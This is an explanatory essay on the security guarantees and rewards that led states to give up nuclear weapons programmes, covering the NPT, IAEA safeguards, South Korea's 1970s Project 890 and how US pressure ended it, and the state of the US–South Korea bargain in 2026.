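# Security guarantees and rewards that led states to renounce nuclear weapons

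## What does a state give up, and what can it be promised in return?

A state renounces nuclear weapons when it ends a weapons programme, or gives up weapons it already has, and undertakes not to try again. This has happened fairly often. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counted some thirty-one countries that had at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s. Of these, seventeen launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s had feared dozens of nuclear-armed states. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, credits the difference mainly to a political climate that the United States created.

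In a few cases, a stronger state (the patron) directly offered a weaker one (the recipient) some mix of protection, money, technology and relief from penalties if it would go without nuclear weapons. The United States persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus sent Russia the warheads left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003.

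### From material to arsenal

A nuclear weapon needs one of two materials. Lack of them is the main obstacle for a state seeking nuclear weapons, according to *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a primer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group.

One thing a state can give up is highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form whose atoms split easily and release energy. Enrichment raises that share, usually in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the heavier atoms from the lighter ones. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium with 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Uranium above 20 per cent is called highly enriched, and weapons programmes generally want 90 per cent or more.

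The other is plutonium, which barely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel until a plant separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. The chemistry is easier than enrichment, but the used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding.

Both routes to a weapon, enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for plutonium, use equipment that also has civilian uses. CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, a teaching page from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes breakout time, the period a country with an enrichment plant would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. It is often a matter of months. This is why so much of the bargaining over nuclear programmes concerns centrifuges and reprocessing plants, long before a country has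 a warhead.

What a state gives up depends on how far its weapons programme has advanced. Programmes proceed roughly in this order: scientists study whether a weapon is feasible, the government decides to pursue one, plants produce the material, engineers build and perhaps test a device, and the armed forces acquire a stockpile with aircraft or missiles to carry it. Kerr (2019) notes in *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* that Libya had imported centrifuge parts and weapons design information but never had a weapon or the ability to make one. A state in that position gives up the chance to build a weapon years later. It keeps its trained engineers, perhaps a research reactor, and the knowledge of what went wrong the first time. Specialists call what remains latent capability, and in an industrial country such as South Korea it can be large.

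Handing over finished warheads is different because inspectors can count them, soldiers can ship them, and the former owner can't quietly resume where it left off once they are gone. Different people also do the checking. The three post-Soviet states sent their warheads to Russia, where inspections took place under US-Russian arms control treaties, and the United States helped pay for destroying the missiles and bombers. The international nuclear inspectorate took no part in verifying the weapons' destruction.

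A state that halts a weapons programme keeps some ability to resume it if its patron later breaks its promises, but outsiders have more trouble confirming that it has stopped. Shipping its warheads away lets a state prove its good faith more easily but leaves it with less leverage afterwards.

### The NPT bargain and the inspectors

All six states made their promises under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though Taiwan's position is unusual because its statehood is disputed. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept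 inspection of all its nuclear material.

In return, the five undertake not to pass weapons to anyone or help others build them. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help others with equipment, materials and know-how undertake to do so. Article VI requires all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Progress on disarmament is a long-running source of complaint. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from a panel of independent experts, puts the world's weapon-usable material at about 1,810 metric tons at the start of 2025, roughly 1,240 of highly enriched uranium and 570 of separated plutonium. A significant fraction is in weapons or available for them.

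None of the treaty's eleven articles obliges anyone to defend a member that is attacked. The preamble only recalls the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The benefits are the same for every member, whether its neighbours are friendly or have tried to conquer it within living memory. For a state with hostile neighbours, access to reactor technology is poor compensation for doing without a deterrent, and it must get anything more from a particular patron in a separate deal.

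The treaty is under some strain. Its members review it at a conference about every five years, and the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the third conference in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under international inspection.

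The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Its system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards. Before the NPT, the agency inspected only the facilities that a state had agreed to open. The treaty requires each state without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive agreement that covers all its nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states are not required to do so, though the Arms Control Association notes that all five have volunteered some civilian sites for safeguards.

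In practice, comprehensive safeguards covered only what a state declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had run a large weapons programme while formally complying with its safeguards agreement. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary add-on that requires a state to report more and lets inspectors into more places. If the evidence is good enough, the agency then draws the "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had the protocol.

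The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals, according to a video at its November 2026 symposium described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), addressed to the agency's board in June, says that the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states but could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had earlier declared, because Iran would not cooperate. A patron can therefore learn a lot from inspections about whether a recipient is keeping its word, provided that the recipient lets the inspectors in.

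### Guarantees and assurances

No inspectorate monitors the patron's side of the bargain, where the wording of the promise matters a good deal. A security guarantee commits the patron to defend the recipient if someone attacks it. NATO is the usual example. Its members agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, although each decides what action it considers necessary. The guarantee to American allies includes a nuclear umbrella, a commitment to deter attacks on them with US nuclear weapons if necessary. Finland and Sweden sought this kind of protection within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

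A security assurance is a weaker pledge, with no duty to fight on the recipient's behalf, and it comes in two forms. A positive assurance is a promise of help. *Negative Security Assurances After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Giovannini, 2022) cites the earliest UN example, Security Council Resolution 255 of June 1968, which the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union backed. It offered assistance to any non-nuclear state that suffered a nuclear attack, but did not specify what the assistance would be. It also relied on the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states now has a veto, so it is least useful when one of them is the attacker.

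A negative assurance is a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against another state. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government gave this assurance to non-nuclear states that belonged to the NPT and complied with it. It reserved the right to change the pledge if other states' non-nuclear strategic weapons advanced far enough. Such a pledge is easy to give because it requires only restraint from the patron, and a later administration can rewrite it in its own review.

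Some negative assurances have more legal weight. Treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a region, such as Latin America, include protocols in which the five nuclear-weapon states bind themselves not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons there. The Latin American treaty is the only one whose protocols all five have ratified. When France ratified the protocols for Africa, it added that nothing in them would impair its right of self-defence, which somewhat weakens its commitment.

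Diplomats distinguish security guarantees from assurances, but other people often confuse them. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave Ukraine assurances. Giovannini's article calls them "negative security assurances", but the magazine that published it used "security guarantees" in the caption of a photograph of a bombed Ukrainian building. Voters in a country that receives assurances can easily make the same mistake and expect troops when they were promised only respect for their country's sovereignty.

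### Rewards, pressure and the order of delivery

A patron can offer rewards as well as protection. A reward is any other benefit, such as money, fuel, reactors, trade or an end to sanctions. The American payments for dismantling Soviet missiles are a clear example. Pressure means threats and penalties, from withholding a loan to imposing sanctions, withdrawing troops and, at the extreme, bombing.

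Real cases nearly always contain both threats and rewards, partly because the same measure can often serve as either. Lifting sanctions can reward only a state that is already under them. A government that relies on a patron's troops will hear an offer to keep them in place as a reminder that they could leave. Patrons also have a motive to combine the two, because a background threat lets them offer less, and a leader who is giving way under threat may badly want a reward to show the public at home. Whether a measure counts as a threat or a reward then depends on where one starts the story. Kerr writes that South Korea and Taiwan gave up the pursuit of nuclear weapons in response to American pressure. That is fair, but the pressure worked because both relied on American protection.

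A harder problem is that the two sides deliver at different times. The recipient closes its reprocessing plant or ships its warheads away now. Most of what the patron promises comes later: aid over several years, trade over decades, and perhaps defence in a war thirty years on, under leaders who did not sign the agreement. By then the weapons that led the patron to negotiate are gone, and so is much of its reason to keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and theorists have built formal models of such bargains. Even if the patron is sincere when it signs, the recipient has to judge, before it disarms, whether keeping the promise will one day be worse for the patron than breaking it.

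Patrons also cannot be sure that recipients will keep their promises. Libya was an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement the whole time it was hiding its nuclear purchases from the IAEA. A state can also leave the treaty openly, since Article X lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and that decision is the state's alone. For a country with a working enrichment plant, three months may not be much shorter than its breakout time.

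The two sides can reduce the problem by making the exchange in steps, so that neither gives up much more than it has received. The patron can also station troops on the recipient's soil, where an attacker would have to fight them. Giovannini proposes writing negative assurances into trade agreements, so that a nuclear-armed state that broke its word would lose something it values. The proposal draws on research into extended deterrence, which has found that threats made to protect allies work better where political and economic ties are close. Giovannini concedes that such clauses probably would not have stopped Vladimir Putin from invading Ukraine in 2022, and that poorer countries might prefer trade deals without them.

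### Which cases count as inducement

In South Korea, Taiwan, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus and Libya, an outside power offered something and the state then gave up a nuclear weapons programme or arsenal. The sample is lopsided because it includes only states that renounced nuclear weapons. It leaves out North Korea, which took fuel and the promise of reactors in the 1990s and later built the bomb. The six cases can therefore show how a successful offer worked, but not how often offers succeed.

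Kerr, by contrast, finds South Africa and Libya the most instructive cases, and gives the three post-Soviet states limited weight because new countries rarely inherit another state's warheads. But he is asking how the rest of the world can become confident that a programme has ended. South Africa does not help show what an offer can achieve.

South Africa built several nuclear devices from highly enriched uranium in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Its government ended the programme in 1989, joined the NPT in July 1991 and, by Kerr's account, had finished dismantling the weapons by that September. No law required any of this, because the UN resolutions that had demanded inspections were not binding. The government then gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any site connected with the programme, and in 1993 the agency reported no sign that sensitive weapons components survived in usable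 form. Much of the world was putting pressure on South Africa through sanctions over apartheid, but no patron offered a defence pledge or an aid package in exchange for the bombs, so the case can't be used to judge the effect of such offers.

Iraq is a poor example for the opposite reason. It had just lost a war when, in April 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 ordered it to eliminate its nuclear weapons programme. Later resolutions halted nearly all its nuclear work and let inspectors go anywhere unannounced and stop vehicles on the road. Kerr doubts that policymakers could easily recreate those conditions. The IAEA had completed most of the dismantling by the end of 1992, but Iraq's early concealment and the inspectors' departure in 1998 left other governments suspicious. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and had found no revived nuclear programme when the United States led an invasion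 in March 2003.

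## Why did South Korea drop its weapons programme, and does the bargain still hold?

South Korea signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1953, after the Korean War, and in 1970 the United States still kept more than 60,000 troops in the country, along with nuclear weapons of its own. President Park Chung-hee, a general who had ruled since a coup in 1961, nevertheless started a nuclear weapons programme.

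### Nixon's withdrawal and Project 890

Early in 1970 Richard Nixon's administration decided to withdraw a US Army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 61,000 to 63,000 American troops there. Park objected strongly. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*, quotes the historian Se Young Jang, who calls the decision "a major catalyst". According to Jang, Park concluded that the Americans might abandon his country whenever their wider strategy required it.

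Park had other reasons to think so. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes them, drawing on a 1978 CIA study. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, Park's official residence. Within days North Korea seized an American ship, the Pueblo, and the United States then spent a year negotiating to free its crew. After North Korea attacked an American spy plane in 1969, Nixon prepared a massive retaliation but took no military action. In 1971 he made his opening to China without consulting Park. Park had gained some influence by sending troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, but he lost it as the United States pulled out of the war.

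The weapons effort, code-named Project 890, began small. From 1972 a single physicist at the Agency for Defense Development, the military's research body, worked on a bomb design with help from an explosives technician. Park authorised a proper design effort in December 1974, and by mid-1975 about fifty people were working on warheads. A much larger group, more than 250 by mid-1976, was trying to convert the American Nike Hercules missile to hit targets up to 350 km away. CIA analysts saw "internal squabbling and technical incompetence" in the warhead team. They also found that nobody had written a study of the pros and cons of having nuclear weapons. Park had decided alone, after a fairly vague briefing.

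The project lacked plutonium, and Choi and Lee (2024) trace the search for it in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*. Park's officials first approached American and Japanese companies about reprocessing technology in January 1972, but dropped the idea when the US government objected. That May they turned to France, whose atomic energy commission sold nuclear technology abroad with considerable independence from the French president. In April 1975 Park's officials signed a contract with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN) for a pilot reprocessing plant. They were also negotiating with Canada for reactors, including a research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in May 1974.

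### Detection, and Canada's condition

South Korea's attempts to buy nuclear technology abroad gave the project away. In July 1974 the outgoing US ambassador, Philip Habib, reported a "visceral feeling" at his embassy that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. Stronger evidence came in November, when aides to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, reported to him that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. The same month a French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017) credits a CIA officer in Seoul, Richard Lawless, with discovering the weapons programme itself. In January 1975 an interagency intelligence study concluded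 that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until April 1975. Its defence ministry and intelligence service had opposed ratification. American officials had been asking for it, but a Canadian diplomat told the US embassy that Park had decided "largely because of Canadian pressure". Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and it made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a large CANDU power reactor. Jang (2017), in *The Effect of ROK-Canada Reactor Deals on Korea's Ratification of the NPT*, finds that Park's government had agreed to ratify by early March 1975, before the United States applied any meaningful pressure.

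Ratifying the NPT was less of an obstacle to Park than it might seem, because the treaty does not forbid reprocessing. He could still buy the French plant, open it to inspectors and shorten the time needed to build a bomb. His diplomats pointed out that South Korea had ratified the treaty and Japan had not, yet the United States had not complained about Japan buying a much bigger reprocessing plant from France.

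### What the United States threatened and offered

The United States campaigned from the spring of 1975 to the following January to stop the reprocessing plant, and its main leverage was the financing for Kori-2, a second American-built power reactor that South Korea wanted. The Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances American exports, was ready to provide a loan of $132 million and another $117 million in credits and guarantees. Congress could object, and in June 1975 the chairman of the responsible House banking subcommittee wrote that it would probably be "most inadvisable" to go ahead unless South Korea promised not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its own control. In an August memo to Kissinger, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Habib, Vest and Lord proposed warning Park's government of this. The letter helped them because the ambassador could present the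 loss of the loan as a forecast of what Congress would do, without mentioning any other penalty.

American officials also claimed that the nuclear cooperation agreement between the two countries let the United States forbid the reprocessing of any fuel it had supplied. South Korea accepted this reading in July. Lodal and Elliott, of the National Security Council staff, privately called it "tortured" in their memo *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. Canada secured a similar veto over fuel from the reactors it supplied. The two vetoes covered nearly all the used fuel that South Korea could expect to have.

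The rewards on offer were modest, and were mostly things South Korea already expected to get. The United States would support a reprocessing plant shared by several East Asian countries, although it told its diplomats not to encourage hopes that South Korea might host it. It would also help with training and with less sensitive nuclear technology. On 25 September, according to The Korea Times (2008), the US ambassador, Richard Sneider, told Park's government that it could have its Canadian reactor if it gave up the French plant.

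Nobody offered South Korea new protection. Lodal and Elliott had complained in July that the State Department's plan ignored the country's "perceived need for long term nuclear guarantees and our inability to provide them". They warned, largely correctly, that even if Park gave up the plant, he would still have his reasons for wanting a bomb and could find another supplier or build a plant himself. Kissinger hesitated for some weeks before approving the approach in August, and State Department officials suspected he was worried about pressing an already nervous ally too hard.

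Park's government twice refused to cancel the plant. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, told Sneider that the plant was for study and research and that cancelling it would ruin South Korea's credibility with France. In October the American deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, raised the matter with the South Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, who argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons. Ingersoll replied that a year of uninterrupted running would yield 20 kg of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type. Hahm admitted that the point was "devastating" and said that cancellation might be necessary if the United States insisted. Lho nevertheless told Sneider on 23 October that his government could not cancel.

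Sneider had urged a "direct, early, and firm" approach in the spring, but in a cable that autumn he wrote that he was reluctant to force a major confrontation with Park and would rather look for a compromise. He suggested pausing construction of the plant for two or three years, during which the United States would let Park know that it understood his interest in an eventual nuclear option. His superiors in Washington strongly opposed this. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo of 18 November, Habib and Lord (1975) argued that the proposal would appear to approve a South Korean bomb, might breach the spirit of American obligations under the NPT, and would let Park use the threat of going nuclear to stop later troop withdrawals. They were more open to a plain five-year moratorium as a fallback, which would let Park back down without losing face.

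The same memo is the clearest statement of how far the Americans were ready to go. Habib and Lord wanted to warn Park's government that it would lose the $249 million if the plant went ahead, and that future nuclear cooperation would suffer. They thought there was "an element of bluff" in the South Korean position. But they ruled out breaking existing contracts, ending private nuclear trade, or making "threats to our political and security relationship". The talking points were to mention the plant's importance for relations as a whole, which a nervous ally could read as a threat. The State Department's science bureau questioned how hard the United States could legitimately press an NPT member over a small plant that was, on its face, compatible with peaceful purposes.

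On 2 December, Kissinger chose to oppose the plant more strongly. Sneider saw the prime minister on 8 December, and Habib, now assistant secretary for East Asia, went to Seoul and pressed Park's chief secretary. French support for the plant was also weakening. Choi and Lee report that SGN representatives met a South Korean nuclear official in Japan on 10 to 12 December and told him that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was holding up approval because he doubted that the plant was purely for peaceful use. Giscard also had a reason to oblige Washington, because he wanted American help with missiles and computers for France's own arsenal.

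In early January 1976 the US Embassy in Seoul advised in *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976) that the Americans could get what they wanted without a "humiliating loss of face and prestige" for Park. Park's government dropped the reprocessing plant that month. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), South Korea assured Canada in writing that it was not pursuing a reprocessing facility, and the sale of the Canadian power reactor went ahead the next day. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister agreed the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

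Project 890 continued for most of 1976, and American warnings about it became broader. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart in May that the United States would review its whole relationship with South Korea if the country insisted on developing nuclear weapons. That included the security relationship, which Habib and Lord had kept out of the dispute six months earlier. Park suspended the project in December.

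### Carter's withdrawal plan

Six weeks later, on 26 January 1977, the new US president, Jimmy Carter, ordered plans for withdrawing American nuclear weapons and the 2nd Infantry Division from South Korea. The timing was very bad for non-proliferation. Carter had campaigned on bringing the ground troops home and disliked Park's treatment of political opponents.

In May the South Korean press carried many speeches and articles about acquiring nuclear weapons. The CIA thought these were meant partly to reassure the public and partly to put pressure on Carter over his plan. In September Park let the missile engineers resume work on the extended-range Nike Hercules, and they test-fired it the following April. Some of the former warhead designers were working on conventional high explosives, a skill that would help if the nuclear project resumed. South Korea had also bought laser equipment that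 looked to the CIA like the start of a small uranium enrichment effort. Even so, the agency reported in June 1978 that it had found no evidence of current weapon design, of any attempt to acquire reprocessing, or of stockpiled material. It expected future decisions to depend mostly on how reliable the American commitment looked to Seoul and how imminent the North Korean threat seemed.

Carter's officials were already trying to slow the troop withdrawal. The United States withdrew about 1,000 troops in 1977 and 500 more in 1978. In 1978 the two countries set up the Combined Forces Command, which put South Korean forces under an American general in peace and war. If North Korea attacked, the United States would be in the war from the first hour, because an American officer would be running it. Hayes and Moon count this among the important reasons Park backed away from the bomb. The command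 can't explain the suspension of Project 890 two years earlier, but it may well help explain why he did not restart it.

Park and Carter met in Seoul on 30 June 1979, and the meeting went badly. History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted* reports that Park asked Carter to imagine dozens of Soviet divisions in Baltimore. Carter told him, "I can't promise that we will freeze forces levels", according to the transcript in The Korea Times' *Declassified dossier sheds light on Seoul-Washington rift over USFK in 1979* (2021). Carter still gave up the withdrawal plan later that year. Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in October.

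Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power next, did so through a coup and a massacre of protesters, and he badly needed American recognition. Ronald Reagan gave it and reaffirmed the US commitment to South Korea's defence. In 1981 Chun cut back the country's nuclear research institute and scrapped what was left of Park's weapons and missile work.

In 1982, however, scientists at the same institute separated a small quantity of plutonium from irradiated uranium and did not tell the IAEA. Others enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. South Korea disclosed the experiments in 2004, and the IAEA's director general reported to its board that November that the plutonium came to less than a gram. He called the failure to report a matter of serious concern. The board took no further action and did not refer the case to the Security Council. A gram is far too little for a weapon, and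 there is no sign that Chun ordered the work. But Park's programme had left South Korea with people who knew how to do it, and they tried it on a laboratory scale despite the country's promise to the United States.

### Did the guarantee stop the programme, or did doubts about it start one?

The defence treaty's wording was the same in 1969, 1975 and 1981, so the treaty alone can't explain both the start and the end of the programme, but Park's confidence in it changed. There is good evidence that doubt started the programme. The design work followed the withdrawal of the American division in 1971, and in June 1975, weeks after the fall of Saigon, Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American umbrella. Missile work resumed in the year Carter announced his troop withdrawal.

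It is harder to show that renewed confidence ended the programme. Hayes and Moon think it was the main reason. They point to Defence Secretary James Schlesinger's visit in August 1975, a new American war plan for a quick offensive northwards, and above all the events of August 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at Panmunjom in the border zone. The United States responded by sending warships and flying B-52 bombers on daily practice runs towards the North. This may have helped persuade Park to suspend Project 890 in December 1976. But he had cancelled the French plant, the most important part of the programme, seven months before the show of force, and his ministers had twice refused to cancel it in the two months after Schlesinger's visit.

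The dates better fit a different explanation, pressure from suppliers. Park's government reversed itself between late October 1975 and late January 1976, as the Americans took their warning about the loan to the prime minister, Canada held back its reactor, and France stopped cooperating. Burr calls the result a successful American effort, and Kerr agrees. Choi and Lee give more of the credit to France. In their view, Park was using the contract to extract benefits from the United States and gave it up once it was clear that Giscard would not honour it. Because the three suppliers were pressing at once, it isn't possible to say which was decisive. The combination probably was, since a loan threat would have meant much less if France had been willing to sell both the plant and the reactors.

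In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), which has South Korea as one of its three main cases, the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka argues that American coercion has done less to prevent proliferation than most analysts assume. He also argues that patrons find it easier to keep an ally from starting a weapons programme than to make it stop one. In his account, a nuclear umbrella depends on troops on the ground to be believable, and an ally may take even a modest redeployment as a sign that the patron is leaving. Where the United States halted an ally's programme, he thinks the main reason was the ally's economic and technological dependence.

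Lanoszka's reading is closer than it looks to the view that pressure succeeded. The November 1975 memo is a plan to exploit South Korea's dependence on American credit, American fuel and Canadian reactors, a dependence its diplomats recognised. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases, that governments give up enrichment or reprocessing when they regard their tie to the United States as vital and believe that fuel-making would endanger it. Lanoszka is most persuasive on what came afterwards. Financial pressure could stop a plant, but it did not address the fear that had made Park want one. If the pressure had been decisive, it should have settled the matter, but Carter's order reopened it within weeks.

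Later events support the emphasis on troops. In 1991 and 1992 the United States removed all its nuclear weapons from South Korea but left most of its conventional forces there. No South Korean weapons programme followed, even though the prospect of losing those nuclear weapons was half of what had alarmed Park in 1977. South Korea was also richer by then, and much stronger compared with the North, so the continued troop presence may not be the only explanation.

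### The bargain since 2023

The bargain still holds, in that South Korea remains in the NPT and has no known weapons programme. But the United States is giving more to maintain it than in the 1970s, and South Koreans trust the bargain less.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and now has missiles that could reach American cities. A US president who defended Seoul would therefore put Los Angeles at risk, which was not true in Park's day. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly that South Korea might have to acquire its own nuclear weapons. Three months later he and Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT and to its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Biden promised to make "every effort to consult" South Korea before using nuclear weapons on the peninsula. The two presidents also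 created a Nuclear Consultative Group to plan for such a crisis and agreed on more frequent visits by American nuclear forces. An American submarine with nuclear missiles docked at Busan that July, the first such visit in about four decades.

The Washington Declaration explicitly exchanged US reassurance for South Korean restraint, an offer Ford's officials never quite managed to make. It gave South Korea a voice in nuclear planning, but the US president alone still decides whether to use the weapons. Presidents Biden and Yoon issued it as a declaration rather than a treaty, and both have since left office, Yoon through impeachment.

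Rewards have grown as well. The nuclear cooperation agreement of 1974 made reprocessing subject to American consent. Its successor, which took effect in November 2015, recognised South Korean research into pyroprocessing, a related method of recycling used fuel, and allowed South Korea to send used fuel abroad for reprocessing (Park Robyug 2025, *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*). The newer agreement runs for twenty years, but *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta 2026) describes both governments as already reconsidering and perhaps expanding it. In October 2025 President Lee Jae-myung and Donald Trump reached security agreements under which South Korea is pursuing nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. The joint fact sheet that the White House published the next month also expressed American support for a process leading to civil enrichment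 and reprocessing in South Korea, whereas in 1975 a pilot reprocessing plant had caused a crisis between the two allies.

The case for this change is reasonable, because South Korea runs a large reactor fleet, exports reactors and has to put its used fuel somewhere. But the plants involved would also supply most of what the country lacks for a weapon. Burr cites South Korean estimates from 2016 that it would take about six months to produce the material for a bomb and another six to nine to develop the detonation device. A working plant would shorten the time needed to produce the material. The current reward makes South Korea more content without weapons but also more able to build them, and nobody can be sure which effect will matter more.

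### Doubts about the umbrella in 2026

Trust in the United States to keep its side of the bargain has fallen sharply since 2025. The US National Defense Strategy of January 2026 described South Korea as able to take primary responsibility for deterring the North, with "critical but more limited" American support. This is close to what Nixon's officials told Park. In *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, van Hooft (2026) notes that the same strategy promised to keep European allies under the American nuclear umbrella while they took over conventional defence. He doubts that nuclear and conventional commitments can be separated so cleanly, because adversaries will be less likely to believe that the United States would fight if fewer American soldiers are at risk. He adds that the administration threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to a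 NATO ally, and went to war with Iran without notifying its allies, then scolded them for not sending ships and threatened to leave NATO.

European governments that doubt the American nuclear guarantee can turn to France and the United Kingdom. In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France will enlarge its arsenal, combine it with conventional precision weapons and hold exercises with several allies. France and the United Kingdom are also coordinating with Germany on deterrence. South Korea has no similar alternative. Its nearest nuclear-armed neighbours are North Korea, China and Russia, and Japan has no nuclear weapons. If a South Korean government stopped trusting the American guarantee, it would have to rely on its many conventional missiles or build a nuclear bomb.

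The joint exercises have become another source of worry. 詹 (2026) writes in *韓國民調： 65%支持擁核、近半認同李在明收回「這個」*, a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, that Trump ordered a drastic cut in Ulchi Freedom Shield, the annual exercise the two armies had planned to hold for ten days in August 2026. Lee wants to take back wartime command of South Korean forces from the American general who heads the Combined Forces Command. This is a natural ambition for a sovereign state with a strong army, but it would loosen the arrangement that reassured Park in 1978.

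Gallup Korea polled 1,001 adults from 25 to 27 August 2026, just after the shortened exercise, and found 65 per cent in favour of having nuclear weapons and 30 per cent against. Support was 78 per cent among backers of the conservative People Power Party and 60 per cent among supporters of Lee's Democratic Party, according to *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성* (김, 2026), a report for the Korean site iNews24. In the same poll, 70 per cent thought their own armed forces stronger than the North's, and only 39 per cent thought North Korea might start a war. So the wish for a bomb doesn't seem to come from a belief that the South would lose a conventional war or that one is near. Mistrust of the United States could explain it, and so could national pride. *Weniger Südkoreaner sind für Vereinigung mit Nordkorea* (ntv, 2026) reports a separate September survey that also found a majority for a South Korean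 bomb, along with a large majority who thought compromise with the North Korean government impossible.

These numbers should be treated with some caution, because poll respondents don't have to weigh the consequences of building a bomb, which would include sanctions, a possible break with the United States and trouble with China. Lee's government has not adopted the idea. However, *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, suggesting that support in either Japan or South Korea could rise rapidly if the other country acquired nuclear weapons first. *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a poll of 1,207 US adults in which 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb, while 58 per cent supported the submarines.

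### The argument over "friendly" proliferation

Some officials and analysts in Washington and Seoul now ask whether a South Korean bomb would be so bad. *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) sets out their case before arguing against it. They argue that if allies could deter their own enemies, the United States might stay out of smaller regional wars, spend less on defending others and concentrate on China. They also argue that an ally's threat to use nuclear weapons in its own defence is easier to believe than an American threat to do so on its behalf. This last point is strong, and it is why the American nuclear umbrella has always been hard to make credible.

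Dalton replies that the United States would still have troops and interests in the region, so a nuclear-armed ally would expose it to more crises and leave it with less control over them. He gives the example of Yoon sending drones over Pyongyang in 2024 to try to provoke a military response that would let him declare martial law, which was dangerous even without South Korean nuclear weapons. Dalton also points out that nuclear weapons tend to last longer than good relations between states. The United States tolerated Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistani technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

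South Korea would face the most danger early, because building an arsenal takes years and other countries would have reason to stop it by sanctions, sabotage or attack. Dalton thinks the danger would fade only when a state had perhaps 100 or more weapons that could survive a first strike. An estimate of a year or so to a first device doesn't cover this longer period. US law would also require sanctions on an ally that sought the bomb, unless the US government found a way round them. Hayes and Moon add that South Korea's reactors depend on foreign uranium and enrichment, which suppliers such as Australia, Canada and the United States would probably cut off.

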